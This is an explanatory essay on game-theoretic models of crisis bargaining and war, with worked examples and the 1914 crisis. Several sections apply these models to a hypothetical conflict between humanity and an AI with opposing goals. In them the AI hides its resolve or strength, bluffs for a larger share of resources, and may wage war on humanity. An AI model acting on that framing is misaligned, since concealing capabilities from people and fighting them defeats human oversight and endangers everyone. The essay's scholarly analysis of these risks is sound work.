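# Private information, bluffing and war in crisis bargaining, between states and between humans and AI

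## Why a war between rational opponents needs explaining

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between opponents who could fight instead. The idea comes from the study of international relations, where the opponents are usually states and the dispute is often about territory. War kills people and destroys wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. Two rational governments should therefore be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. They often do, but wars still happen, and political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why.

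The usual statement of the puzzle is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. He sorted the existing explanations into three kinds. People may be irrational and neglect the losses war brings. Leaders may enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Or leaders may weigh every loss and risk and still end up fighting. Fearon worked only on the last kind, though he thought the others mattered a good deal in practice. He argued that nobody can judge how much irrationality or bad politics contributes to war without first knowing what two rational opponents would do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the same model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems.

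### War as a costly lottery

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. For states, x could be the proportion of the territory between them that A controls.

If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes the whole prize. With probability 1 − p, B wins and takes it. Whoever wins, A pays a cost c_A and B pays a cost c_B, and both costs are greater than zero. Fearon calls this a costly lottery. What each side can expect from it is its chance of winning minus its cost:

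A's value for war = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A = p − c_A

B's value for war = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − c_B = 1 − p − c_B

These are the two sides' reservation values. A reservation value is what a side expects from war, and so the least it will accept in a settlement. A prefers a settlement to war when x is greater than p − c_A. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to x being less than p + c_B. Both prefer the settlement when

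p − c_A < x < p + c_B

This interval is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war, unless one end falls below 0 or above 1, in which case the range is cut off at that limit. Changing the chance of winning moves the range up or down but does not close it, so a settlement that both sides prefer to war exists as long as fighting is costly for both.

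Fearon defines each side's cost of war relative to what that side could gain by winning, so it reflects more than damage. Two states with little to win from each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would hurt neither of them much. A side that cares a great deal about the prize has a low cost, even if it expects to lose many people.

Fearon illustrates this with two people bargaining over $100, which they keep if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. In the notation above, p is 0.5, both costs are 0.2, and the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

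Now suppose they fight anyway. The winner ends up with $80, more than any split in the range would have given, and the loser is down $20. But fighting has cost them $40 in total. If the loser had handed over the $100 instead, both would have been $20 better off. Fearon calls war inefficient ex post, meaning that once it is over, both sides can see that they could have had the same outcome without the losses from fighting. Both could foresee this, so we need to explain what stopped them from agreeing beforehand.

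### Two answers that miss the question

Anarchy, the absence of any government above states, explains why states are free to fight, but not why they choose war when less destructive options exist. The two people in the example are also free to burn $40, but that gives them no reason to do it. Fearon traces the common view that wars happen because nothing prevents them to Kenneth Waltz's *Man, the State, and War* (1959), which placed the root of war in anarchy. The related idea of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, explains fear and rivalry but not why the frightened states could not strike a deal.

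Another reply is that each side expects to gain from the war, which can easily be true for one side. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A holds half of it and has a 90 percent chance of winning a war for all of it, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.8 to A, more than the 0.5 it has now. But war is worth nothing to B, so B should be willing to concede almost anything to avoid it. Both would do better with a settlement that gave A 0.85 and B 0.15. A therefore has good reason to fight only if B offers too little, and we still need to explain why B would do that.

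If the two sides agree on the odds, their war values add up to 1 − c_A − c_B, which is less than the 1 they already share. They therefore cannot both expect war to improve on the status quo unless at least one of them likes gambling. An explanation in which both expect to gain assumes, without explaining why, that they disagree about the odds or that at least one of them likes gambling.

### What the result assumes

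Fearon's result assumes that there is one true chance of winning, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided into shares of any size. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the consequences depend on which one does.

Two sides may hold different estimates of their chances of winning, and if both are optimistic, the range of deals they would accept can disappear. If each person in the $100 example is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split gives both of them that much. If each puts its chances at 60 percent, each wants at least $40, which leaves $20 to spare. At 70 percent, each wants at least $50, which leaves nothing to spare. In general, a deal becomes impossible once the two estimates add up to more than 1 by more than the combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize.

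Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in explaining how rational opponents could disagree that much. Two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. By this strict standard, generals who reach different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated are not fully rational.

Even private knowledge may not sustain the disagreement, because each side can learn from the other's willingness to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, show this with dice. Alice and Bob each roll one die and see only their own. The higher number wins, but the contest takes place only if both agree to it, and each then pays a small fee. Judging by her own die alone, Alice would play on a 4, 5 or 6, and so would Bob. But if Bob agrees to play, he must have at least a 4, so Alice's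 4 can do no better than tie, and she should refuse. Bob reasons the same way. Once both refuse to play a 4, a 5 can do no better than tie either, which leaves only sixes. Two sixes would tie and both players would still pay the fee, so neither agrees to play, whatever they roll.

The proof covers situations where war happens only if both sides choose it, and where either side can fall back on a settlement whose terms don't depend on their behavior in the crisis. In real crises, one side can often attack alone. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that the criticism doesn't apply to standard bargaining models, because these specify how optimism leads to fighting. For instance, a side may knowingly make a demand that carries some risk of refusal. Another version of the reply, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, accepts the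 mathematics but calls two of the assumptions implausible, and finds that if either is relaxed, war occurs once the sides are optimistic enough. That seems right for crises. The dice game still makes it hard to offer optimism as a complete explanation, since one must also explain why neither side takes the other's stubbornness as a warning.

The assumption about gambling is easier to accept. It requires a side to like half the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Cautious sides prefer the half, so their bargaining range is wider than the formula gives and exists even if war costs nothing. A side that enjoys risk can eliminate the range. Suppose both opponents value a share at its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter of the whole to them. With even odds and a cost of 0.05, war is worth 0.45 to each, and each would need about 67 percent of the prize to stay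 at peace, which they cannot both have. Fearon compares a leader of this type to a compulsive gambler, who keeps accepting bets that should end in the loss of his state and regime. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception.

### Prizes that nobody can split

The remaining explanation is that the prize can't be divided. If the $100 were a single object that only one person could own, the possible outcomes would be 0 and 1, neither of which lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so war would look rational. The usual example is the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should have it.

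Fearon accepted that rational states could fight over something they can't divide, but he doubted that this explained many wars. Most disputes between states have several dimensions, so a side that loses on one can gain on another. One state can also pay the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Taking turns or drawing lots can work too, at least in principle. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. The rival princes could have alternated on the Spanish throne. Nobody proposed this, which Fearon attributes to politics, since the scheme would have broken too many conventions to survive at home.

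Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that even when the prize is indivisible, there is a peaceful arrangement that both opponents prefer to war. War over such a prize is already an expensive lottery, and the opponents could hold the same lottery without the expense. In the $100 example, a coin toss for the whole sum is worth $50 to each person, while the fight offers the same even chance and is worth $30. But the opponents may lack a way to make the loser of the toss accept the result. Powell compares this to two firms in a contract dispute, who would rather go to arbitration than to court, provided that the arbitration is binding. His argument also covers opponents who like risk, because they too would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no expense.

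On Powell's account, indivisibility is part of the problem of keeping promises rather than a separate cause of war. Some teaching materials still treat it as separate, such as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023), which list indivisible goods, uncertainty and shifting power as the three rationalist causes of war.

Powell also drew attention to a cost of peace that the basic model, and so the bargaining range above, leaves out. Armed opponents each have to keep paying for the forces that deter the other. If that spending is high enough and goes on for long enough, a side may prefer to fight once and remove the threat.

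### The two explanations that remain

Fearon concluded that only two mechanisms explain why rational opponents miss a deal that both prefer to war. One combines private information with incentives to misrepresent it. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. It would not be enough to cause war by itself, because the two sides could tell each other the truth and find a deal both prefer. But each side also wants a larger share and can gain by exaggerating or hiding its strength or willingness to fight, so the two sides either don't tell the truth or aren't believed. The other is the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later have reason to break it, which can happen even when neither side has any secrets.

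A side can have private information about its capability or its resolve. Capability is anything that changes its chance of winning, such as weapons, tactics or allies. Resolve is its willingness to fight, which is higher when its cost of war is lower relative to the stakes. In the $100 example, if new weapons raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, both ends of the range move up by $10. If A instead comes to care more about the prize, so that its cost falls from $20 to $10, A's minimum rises from $30 to $40 and the upper end stays at $70.

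How the two sides divide the range depends on their bargaining leverage, meaning whatever lets a side get a larger share without fighting. One source of leverage is moving first. In Fearon's simplest model, A moves first by taking a share, and B can accept this or fight. A fully informed A takes $70 and leaves B the $30 that B would expect from war. If B moves first instead, B takes the $70. Other sources are a high reservation value and the opponent's belief about that value. Because that belief may be wrong, a side can have leverage that it would lose if the opponent learned the truth.

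### Humanity as side A, an AI as side B

The same reasoning applies to opponents that are not states. Goldstein counts any large-scale, sustained and violent conflict fought for some goal as war. The AI side might be one very capable system, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a corporation or government made up of different AIs. Most wars today are civil wars, and Goldstein suggests that humans and AIs could resemble two ethnic groups in conflict within one country.

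Goldstein restricts the model to AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, that can reason about what their opponent will do, and whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Much weaker systems pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with humanity than a person has to bargain with an ant-hill. Fearon's formula similarly shows how little humanity could gain by bargaining with a much stronger AI. If humanity had a 2 percent chance of winning and a cost of war of 0.3, while the AI's cost was only 0.01, peaceful settlements would exist, but they would give humanity a share of only 0 to 0.03 of what was in dispute.

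Suppose humanity is side A and an AI is side B, so that x is the share of the disputed resources that humanity keeps and p is humanity's chance of winning a war. If p is 0.6 and war costs humanity 0.2 and the AI 0.1, humanity's reservation value is 0.4 and the AI's is 0.3. Any settlement that leaves humanity between 0.4 and 0.7 is then better for both than war. These figures are calculations from Fearon's model, not estimates for real systems.

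Treating humanity as a single player with a single set of interests is a large simplification, larger than the one Fearon makes for states. It is also harder to estimate what an AI would lose in a war than what a state would lose. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory. Human governments normally consider the loss of these when they judge how badly an enemy wants to avoid war. If an AI has none of them to lose, humans would have to work out what, if anything, takes their place.

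## Hidden resolve and hidden capabilities as causes of war

If humans cannot tell what an AI would lose in a war, they cannot tell how small a share it would accept to avoid one. States have the same difficulty with each other. Fearon used a short game to show how this ignorance can lead a rational side to knowingly risk war. Here A is again humanity and B is an AI, though the arithmetic is the same for two states.

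### A demand that B may refuse

As before, A moves first and demands a share x, and B then accepts or fights. B cannot make a counteroffer and A cannot lower its demand afterwards, so game theorists call this a take-it-or-leave-it game. Fearon had in mind a state that seizes some territory and leaves its neighbor to choose between accepting the loss and going to war.

Suppose both sides know p, A's chance of winning, and c_A, A's cost of war, but only B knows its own cost c_B. War is worth 1 − p − c_B to B. B therefore fights when A's demand leaves it less than that, which rearranges to

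c_B < x − p

The right-hand side is the amount by which A's demand exceeds A's chance of winning. The more resolved B is, the smaller the excess needed to make it fight.

A does not know c_B, but it has some idea of how likely each value is. Write H(x − p) for the probability that c_B is below x − p, which is also the probability of war if A demands x. A can then expect

H(x − p) × (p − c_A) + [1 − H(x − p)] × x

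The first part is what A gets from war and the second is what it gets from a settlement, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts, but B is less likely to accept it. Slantchev and Tarar call this the risk-return trade-off.

To find A's best demand, suppose A raises x by a tiny amount. It gains that amount from every B that still accepts. But the increase also drives some Bs to fight, namely those that were only just willing to accept. From each of these A would have had x, and it now gets p − c_A, so it loses x − p + c_A. If h(x − p) is the density of Bs at that margin, meaning how thickly their costs cluster there, the gain and the loss balance when

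h(x − p) / [1 − H(x − p)] = 1 / (x − p + c_A)

This is Fearon's solution. It holds if the left-hand side never falls as x rises, which is true of many common distributions. There are two exceptions. If A's cost is high enough, A demands only p, which every B accepts. At the other extreme, A may do best to demand the whole prize. Fearon proved that the risk of war is above zero whenever A's cost is small enough.

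### When A does not know B's resolve

Suppose p is 0.5, A's cost is 0.1, and B's cost could be anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely. War is worth 0.4 to A. A can demand 0.5 without any risk of war, because that leaves B with 0.5, the most it could expect from fighting. For a larger demand x, up to 0.9, the probability of war is (x − 0.5) / 0.4.

| A's demand | Probability of war | What A can expect |
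|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.400 |

When B's cost is equally likely to take any value from 0 to some maximum C, Fearon's condition simplifies to

x = p + (C − c_A) / 2

Here A demands 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Every B with a cost below 0.15 refuses, so war follows with probability 0.375. A expects 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.625 × 0.65, or 0.556. B gets 0.35 if it accepts and 0.425 on average if it fights, so its expected share before its cost is known is 0.378. The two shares add up to 0.934, and the missing 0.066 is the expected loss from fighting.

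A runs this risk even though it knows that any demand between 0.4 and 0.5 would suit both sides, whatever B's cost is. Asking for 0.65 instead of 0.5 raises A's expected share by only 0.056, even allowing for the 37.5 percent chance of war. B's expected share falls by 0.122, but A makes the demand because it considers only its own share.

A takes less risk when its own cost of war is higher. If that cost were 0.3, A would demand 0.55 and the probability of war would fall to 0.125. At 0.4 or more, A would take no risk at all. As A's cost approaches zero, the probability of war rises toward one half.

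Some Bs gain from A's ignorance. A B with a cost of 0.3 would accept as little as 0.2, but it gets 0.35 because A cannot distinguish it from a more resolved B. The difference of 0.15 is its informational rent, the extra share a side gets because its opponent does not know how little it would accept. The least resolved B, with a cost of 0.4, has a rent of 0.25. The most resolved Bs have none, since they fight and get only what war is worth to them. B's average rent is 0.078, the difference between its expected share of 0.378 and its average reservation value of 0.3.

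A risks war to reduce this rent. If A made the safe demand of 0.5, B's rent would average 0.2. A cannot rely on B to state its cost of war truthfully, because a B with a high cost would gain by claiming a low one.

### When A does not know B's strength

Now suppose both sides know that war would cost each of them 0.1, but only B knows the odds. It may have weapons or plans that A has not discovered. All A knows is that its own chance of winning lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, with every value equally likely, so its average chance is 0.55. A low p now means a strong B. B fights when 1 − x is less than 1 − p − 0.1, which means when

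p < x − 0.1

A could demand 0.4, which even the strongest B would accept. It asks for more partly because of how little a slightly higher demand puts at risk. For the B that is only just willing to accept, p equals x − 0.1. If A pushes that B into fighting, A gets p − 0.1, which is x − 0.2, instead of x. A loses 0.2, the two sides' combined costs, whatever the size of the demand.

What changes as A asks for more is the number of Bs that still accept. Those are the Bs for which p lies between x − 0.1 and 0.8. A gains by raising its demand as long as that interval is wider than 0.2, and stops when

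0.8 − (x − 0.1) = 0.2

This gives a demand of 0.7. B refuses if p is below 0.6, so the probability of war is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. A's expected payoff is 0.49, which is better than the safe 0.4. B's expected payoff is 0.39, including 0.04 of informational rent. On average, fighting destroys 0.12 of the prize.

The same steps give a general rule. Let A's chance of winning be equally likely to take any value from p_L to p_H. A stops raising its demand when the interval of Bs that still accept is as wide as c_A + c_B. If the whole interval is narrower than that from the start, A makes the safe demand. War therefore has a positive probability only if

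p_H − p_L > c_A + c_B

and its probability is then 1 − (c_A + c_B) / (p_H − p_L). With costs of 0.1 each and a spread of 0.25, for example, the probability of war would be 0.2. If each side's cost rose to 0.25 while the spread stayed at 0.5, there would be no war.

The exact threshold depends on every value of p being equally likely. Slantchev and Tarar solve the game for an opponent that is either strong or weak. In their version, A takes the risk if the probability that B is strong is no higher than

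gap / (gap + c_A + c_B)

where the gap is the difference between A's chance of beating a weak B and its chance of beating a strong one. If strong and weak are equally likely, the rule is the same as before, and the gap must be at least as large as the combined costs. But if A sees only a one-in-ten chance that B is strong, a gap one ninth as large as the combined costs is enough. A small uncertainty can therefore lead to war if A is confident that it faces the weaker opponent.

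When B's strength is hidden, A also ends up fighting the opponents it is least likely to beat, because the stronger Bs are the ones that refuse its demand. In the example, A's chance of winning averages 0.7 against the Bs that accept and 0.45 against those that refuse. A's chance of winning in the example with hidden costs is 0.5 against every B, so the Bs that refuse are no harder to beat than those that accept.

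Fey and Ramsay (2019) write in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* that if only costs are hidden, a side needs to know how likely its opponent is to fight. If strength is hidden, it also needs to know which opponents would fight. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the object's value. A bidder who foresees this bids less. Similarly, a rational A considers its chance of winning against the opponents that would refuse its demand, not its average chance against all opponents.

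### Whether war requires a disagreement about strength

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". He thought that nations that agreed on it were very unlikely to fight. Political scientists use the term "mutual optimism" for the case where both sides expect to do well in a war.

Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 100 percent. Russia made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders believed that Japan, as the weaker side, would have to settle for less. Fearon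 traces much of the disagreement to private information. Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of Russian forces in the region, and Japanese leaders knew better than anyone how much a decade of reform had improved their largely untested army.

But Fearon rejected Blainey's claim that agreement about strength makes war very unlikely. In the example with hidden costs, both sides know that each has an even chance of winning, and war still follows 37.5 percent of the time, so hidden resolve alone can cause war. He cites other writers who have explained wars this way, arguing that Germany misjudged whether Britain and Russia would fight in 1914, that North Korea misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and that the United States then misjudged whether China would defend the North. None of these explanations requires the two sides to have disagreed about who would win.

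Blainey also explains the disagreement between states differently from Fearon. He blamed moods, patriotic fervor and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. These may well cause wars, but they are failures of rationality, which Fearon set aside.

### Whether rational opponents can knowingly disagree

Besides Harsanyi's argument, Fearon cited a stronger result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, from *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann considered two rational people who start from the same beliefs and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end, their estimates must be equal, because each treats the other's disagreement as evidence.

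Aumann's result does not rule out disagreement in the example with hidden strength, because the estimates there are not common knowledge. Before making its demand, A puts its chance of winning at 0.55, while B may know that it is 0.3. A realizes that B is better informed, but it learns something about what B knows only if B refuses. A can then infer that p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, and it lowers its estimate to 0.45.

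Fey and Ramsay built their 2007 argument against mutual optimism on inferences of this kind. The dice game described earlier illustrates it, and the general proof is short. Suppose that war happens only if both sides choose it over a settlement that either could have had. Then, on average across all the circumstances in which they would go to war, each side must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement. But their shares of the settlement add up to 1, and their values for war add up to less than 1, so they cannot both expect to do at least as well by fighting. There are therefore no circumstances in which they would go to war.

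The averaging works because war is public. When war is about to start, both sides know that their circumstances belong to the collection, and each can consider what that implies about the other's information. Fey and Ramsay show that the result survives some kinds of irrationality, such as a leader who ignores bad news. It can fail if the two sides start with different beliefs for reasons other than different information.

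Fey and Ramsay also put the argument less formally. If one side has refused a demand and both know that war is coming, but they still have a hotline, at least one of them would want to call with an offer that the other would accept. In the example with hidden strength, A would want to make that call. After a refusal, war is worth only 0.35 to A on average, so A would rather make the safe demand of 0.4, but the rules of the game don't allow a second demand. Fey and Ramsay attribute war in such games to A being stuck with its first demand rather than to mutual optimism.

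This argument requires leaders to treat an opponent's stubbornness as evidence of its strength, and Fearon doubted that they do. If private information about strength were often important, diplomatic records should show leaders reasoning that an opponent that would not back down was probably stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. If he is right, leaders may seldom make the inference that keeps the peace in Fey and Ramsay's proof. But his observation is also evidence against secrets being the main source of disagreements about strength. Fearon suggested that leaders' limited ability to work through complicated military questions might matter more.

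### The assumptions that decide the dispute

Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay had ruled out war by taking away one side's ability to start it. They modeled a version of the game with a hotline, in which one side is satisfied with the status quo and the other would rather fight than live with it. Whenever the dissatisfied side chooses war, the satisfied side can reopen negotiations. War never happens, but the status quo never changes either, because the satisfied side has no reason to concede anything to an opponent that cannot attack without its consent. The dissatisfied side ends up with less than it would expect from fighting, whether or not either side has private information.

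They made the same objection to the original proof, using an example in which neither side has private information. Each side has an even chance of winning and a cost of 0.25, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives the first side 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second would rather fight, but under Fey and Ramsay's assumptions the first can choose to negotiate, and the second must then accept 0.2.

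Slantchev and Tarar also denied that a refusal always leaves A wanting to make a safe offer. Suppose B's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 percent, each equally likely, and war costs each side 0.1. A does best to offer B 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses, it must be one of the two stronger types, each equally likely. If A then unexpectedly got a second chance, it would offer 0.4, which the strongest B would still refuse. The same happens in the earlier example with hidden strength. Once B has refused a demand of 0.7, A would prefer the safe demand of 0.4 to certain war, but it would do better still by demanding 0.5, which a third of the remaining Bs would fight rather than accept.

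The dispute is about the proof's two assumptions: that either side can secure peace on its own, and that the terms of the settlement do not depend on what the sides do during the crisis. Fey and Ramsay chose these assumptions to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, without claiming that they were realistic. They noted that if the terms did depend on behavior, war could break out even between fully informed opponents. Real crises seldom meet either assumption, since a government can usually attack alone and makes threats because they may improve the terms.

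### What counts as mutual optimism

That leaves open whether "mutual optimism" correctly describes the problem. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) dropped the assumption that both sides must choose war and let either side start one. War is then possible, but they argued that it does not require both sides to be optimistic. There is some risk of war whenever one side's private information might make it prefer war to the peaceful alternative.

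Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic when it is confident enough that B is weak, and B optimistic when B is strong. With these definitions, war occurs in their two-type game exactly when both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay object that A's optimism concerns whether B will accept its offer, and that only B has private information. The first objection is a good one because A counts as optimistic at the same threshold at which it makes a risky demand, so the match between optimism and war is largely built into the definition.

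Fey and Ramsay prefer a stricter test for bargaining models. Mutual optimism exists when the two sides' values for war, each judged on that side's own information, add up to more than the whole prize, so that no division would satisfy both. In the example with hidden strength, war is worth 0.45 to A before it makes its demand and 0.9 − p to B. These values add up to more than 1 only when p is below 0.35, but B fights whenever p is below 0.6, so only one war in six begins with mutual optimism by this test. In the other five, some division would have satisfied both sides on their own estimates, but A asked for too much. Fey and Ramsay would not accept this example as a full case of mutual optimism, since only B has private information, but it shows that the share of wars attributed to mutual optimism can depend heavily on the definition.

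Their 2019 paper gives an example in which both sides have secrets after a new weapon, such as poison gas, appears. Each country can attack with the weapon, has only a defense against it, such as gas masks, or has neither. These three positions are equally likely, and each country knows only its own. A country that can attack with the weapon has a 90 percent chance of beating an unprepared country but only a 30 percent chance of beating one with just the defense. All other pairings are even. Peace is worth 0.5 to each country, and fighting reduces each country's payoff by less than 1/15. Based only on its own information, a country with either the weapon or the defense puts its chance of winning at about 57 percent, high enough to prefer war.

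In the only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies that neither country would gain by changing on its own, attackers fight and the others do not. Two protected countries therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic. Each is optimistic because it might be facing an attacker, but an attacker would start the war anyway. A protected country's own choice matters only if its opponent is holding back, and against such an opponent its odds are only even. An attacker does go to war with an unprepared country, which expects to lose.

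War can begin even when both sides are pessimistic. In a second example from the same paper, two-thirds of countries are strong and the rest are vulnerable. A strong country beats a vulnerable one 65 percent of the time, and all other pairings are even. War costs each side between 0.05 and 0.15. Based only on its own information, a strong country puts its chances at 55 percent, which is too low to justify the cost. But if it expects every strong opponent to attack, it can infer that an opponent who holds back is vulnerable, and attacking a vulnerable opponent is worth more than 0.5. In this equilibrium, strong countries fight because they expect each other to. The same game also has a peaceful equilibrium in which nobody attacks, so private information alone does not determine whether there is a war.

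### How much depends on the bargaining procedure

The take-it-or-leave-it game gives A all the bargaining power, which is rare in real negotiations. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, found that when neither side has all the power, some equilibria avoid the risk that A takes here. A result from a single game may therefore depend more on the game's rules than on private information.

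Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold under any bargaining procedure, with offers in any order and with or without a mediator. They used a theorem called the revelation principle, by which the outcome of any procedure could also come from a simpler one where each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So to show that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is enough to show that none of these simpler ones can.

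They found that hidden resolve and hidden strength have sharply different effects. If only resolve, meaning each side's cost of war, is hidden, some bargaining procedures avoid war altogether. In the example with hidden costs, a mediator who knew only that the odds were even could propose an equal split. A would accept because it expects only 0.4 from war, and B would accept because, however resolved it is, it can't expect more than 0.5 from fighting. War occurs in the take-it-or-leave-it game because A can raise its expected payoff to 0.556 by demanding more than half.

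If strength is hidden and war does little enough damage, every procedure that leaves both sides free to refuse carries some risk of war. In the example with hidden strength, a procedure that never led to war would have to give every B the same share, because otherwise a weak B would imitate whichever B got the most. That share would have to be at least 0.6, which is what the strongest B expects from war. A would learn nothing about which B it faced, so it would still insist on at least 0.45. These shares add up to 1.05, more than there is to divide.

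When every value of p is equally likely, a procedure that always avoids war exists only if the spread in p is at most twice the combined costs, which is 0.4 in this example. If the spread is between 0.2 and 0.4, the take-it-or-leave-it game carries a risk of war that a better procedure could remove. Above 0.4, no procedure can remove the risk if the two sides have only the disputed prize to divide. Fey and Ramsay note that a third country or an international organization could still help by paying both sides to settle. With the spread of 0.5 assumed here, a subsidy worth 0.05 of the prize would be just enough to prevent war.

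## Bluffing, costly signals and hidden strength

In the take-it-or-leave-it games, A makes its demand without first hearing from B. In the example with hidden costs, A demands 0.65 and fights a B whose cost of war is 0.05, although both would have preferred a demand of 0.5. Fearon added a round of talk to his game to find out whether it would help if B warned A beforehand.

### Why A ignores what B says

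In this version, B first says whatever it likes, such as which interests it would fight over, and A then makes its demand as before. B gives up nothing by making these statements, and A cannot check them. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Fearon found that A makes the same demand whatever B says, and that the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

To see why, suppose one statement led A to demand 0.5, while any other led it to demand 0.65. Every B would then make that statement, whether its cost was 0.05 or 0.3. The B with a cost of 0.3 would keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.35. Since A would hear the same statement from every B, it would learn nothing and go back to demanding 0.65.

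Fearon's proof generalizes this. A can always get p by demanding p, which every B accepts, so A never makes a demand that is sure to bring war. At least some of the Bs that hear a given demand must therefore be willing to accept it. If two statements led to different demands, the Bs willing to accept the larger one would switch to the other statement and keep more. So all statements must lead to the same demand. Since that demand is A's best choice after every statement, it is also A's best choice on average, and A would have made it even if B had said nothing.

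B's words may still change what A believes. Bs that are more resolved might tend to make one particular statement, and A might then rightly think war more likely after hearing it. But 0.65 must remain A's best demand whichever statement B makes, and the overall risk of war stays at 37.5 percent.

Fearon proved this result only for cases where A does not choose its demand at random. He suspected that it held more widely but could not prove it. The result also assumes that a statement does not affect either side's payoffs. If the same opponents expect to meet again in similar disputes, a reputation for honesty may be worth more to B than one successful bluff. Nor does the result cover claims that A can check, because these are not cheap talk.

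Cheap talk can also work when the two sides are bargaining over more than the size of one share. Fearon mentions research in economics in which it credibly conveys a willingness to negotiate seriously. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, modeled a crisis over two issues and found that cheap talk about resolve could have large effects on what the other side believed and did. Every B wants to seem as resolved as possible when there is only one issue, but when there are two, a B that insists on one may give up its chance of a concession on the other, so its choice can reveal something about its resolve. In Trager's model, a state can sometimes even convince its opponent that it will fight unless it gets its way on both.

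### Warnings and concealment in July 1914

Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply find out from Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia. But on July 21, after Germany had secretly endorsed the Austrian plan to crush Serbia, the Russian foreign minister did warn the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against the Serbs.

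German leaders had discounted such warnings in advance. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had good reason to sound determined whether or not it meant to fight, so its words did little to change German minds. On July 26, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg worried that France and Britain might likewise mistake German mobilization for a bluff and so commit themselves to Russia.

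Bethmann was meanwhile hiding how firmly Germany stood behind Austria. If this came out, Germany would look like the aggressor, which could cost him the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking London directly what it would do in a war and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. As a result, Fearon suggests, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until July 29. By then Austria and Germany would have found it much harder to back down.

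Misrepresentation does not fully explain the First World War, because German leaders also feared Russia's growing power, which made them readier to gamble. But the crisis shows both parts of Fearon's mechanism. Berlin disbelieved a true warning because a bluffer would have given the same one, and Bethmann's own pretense kept him from asking the question he most needed answered.

### Signals that a bluffer could not afford

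B can make its words more credible by backing them with a costly signal, an action too burdensome for a weaker or less resolved side to imitate. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country and making promises that would be politically painful to break. Even a burdensome action does not help A distinguish a resolved B from an unresolved one if both would take it.

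His 1997 paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divides these signals into two kinds. A state sinks costs when it bears the cost of the signal immediately, whatever happens afterwards, as when it spends money on mobilization. It ties its hands when it would suffer a penalty only if it backed down, as when a leader makes a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Many actions do both. For example, a government that mobilizes publicly spends money and also puts its reputation at stake.

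The two kinds can have opposite effects on the risk of war. Suppose A is considering seizing a province from B. A resolved side values the province at 100 and an unresolved side values it at 30, and each side knows only its own value. In a war, each side has an even chance of winning the province and loses 20 from the fighting whether or not it wins. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to a resolved side and 0.5 × 30 − 20 = −5 to an unresolved one. Going without the province and without a war is worth 0. A has a 20 percent chance of being resolved, and B has a 10 percent chance.

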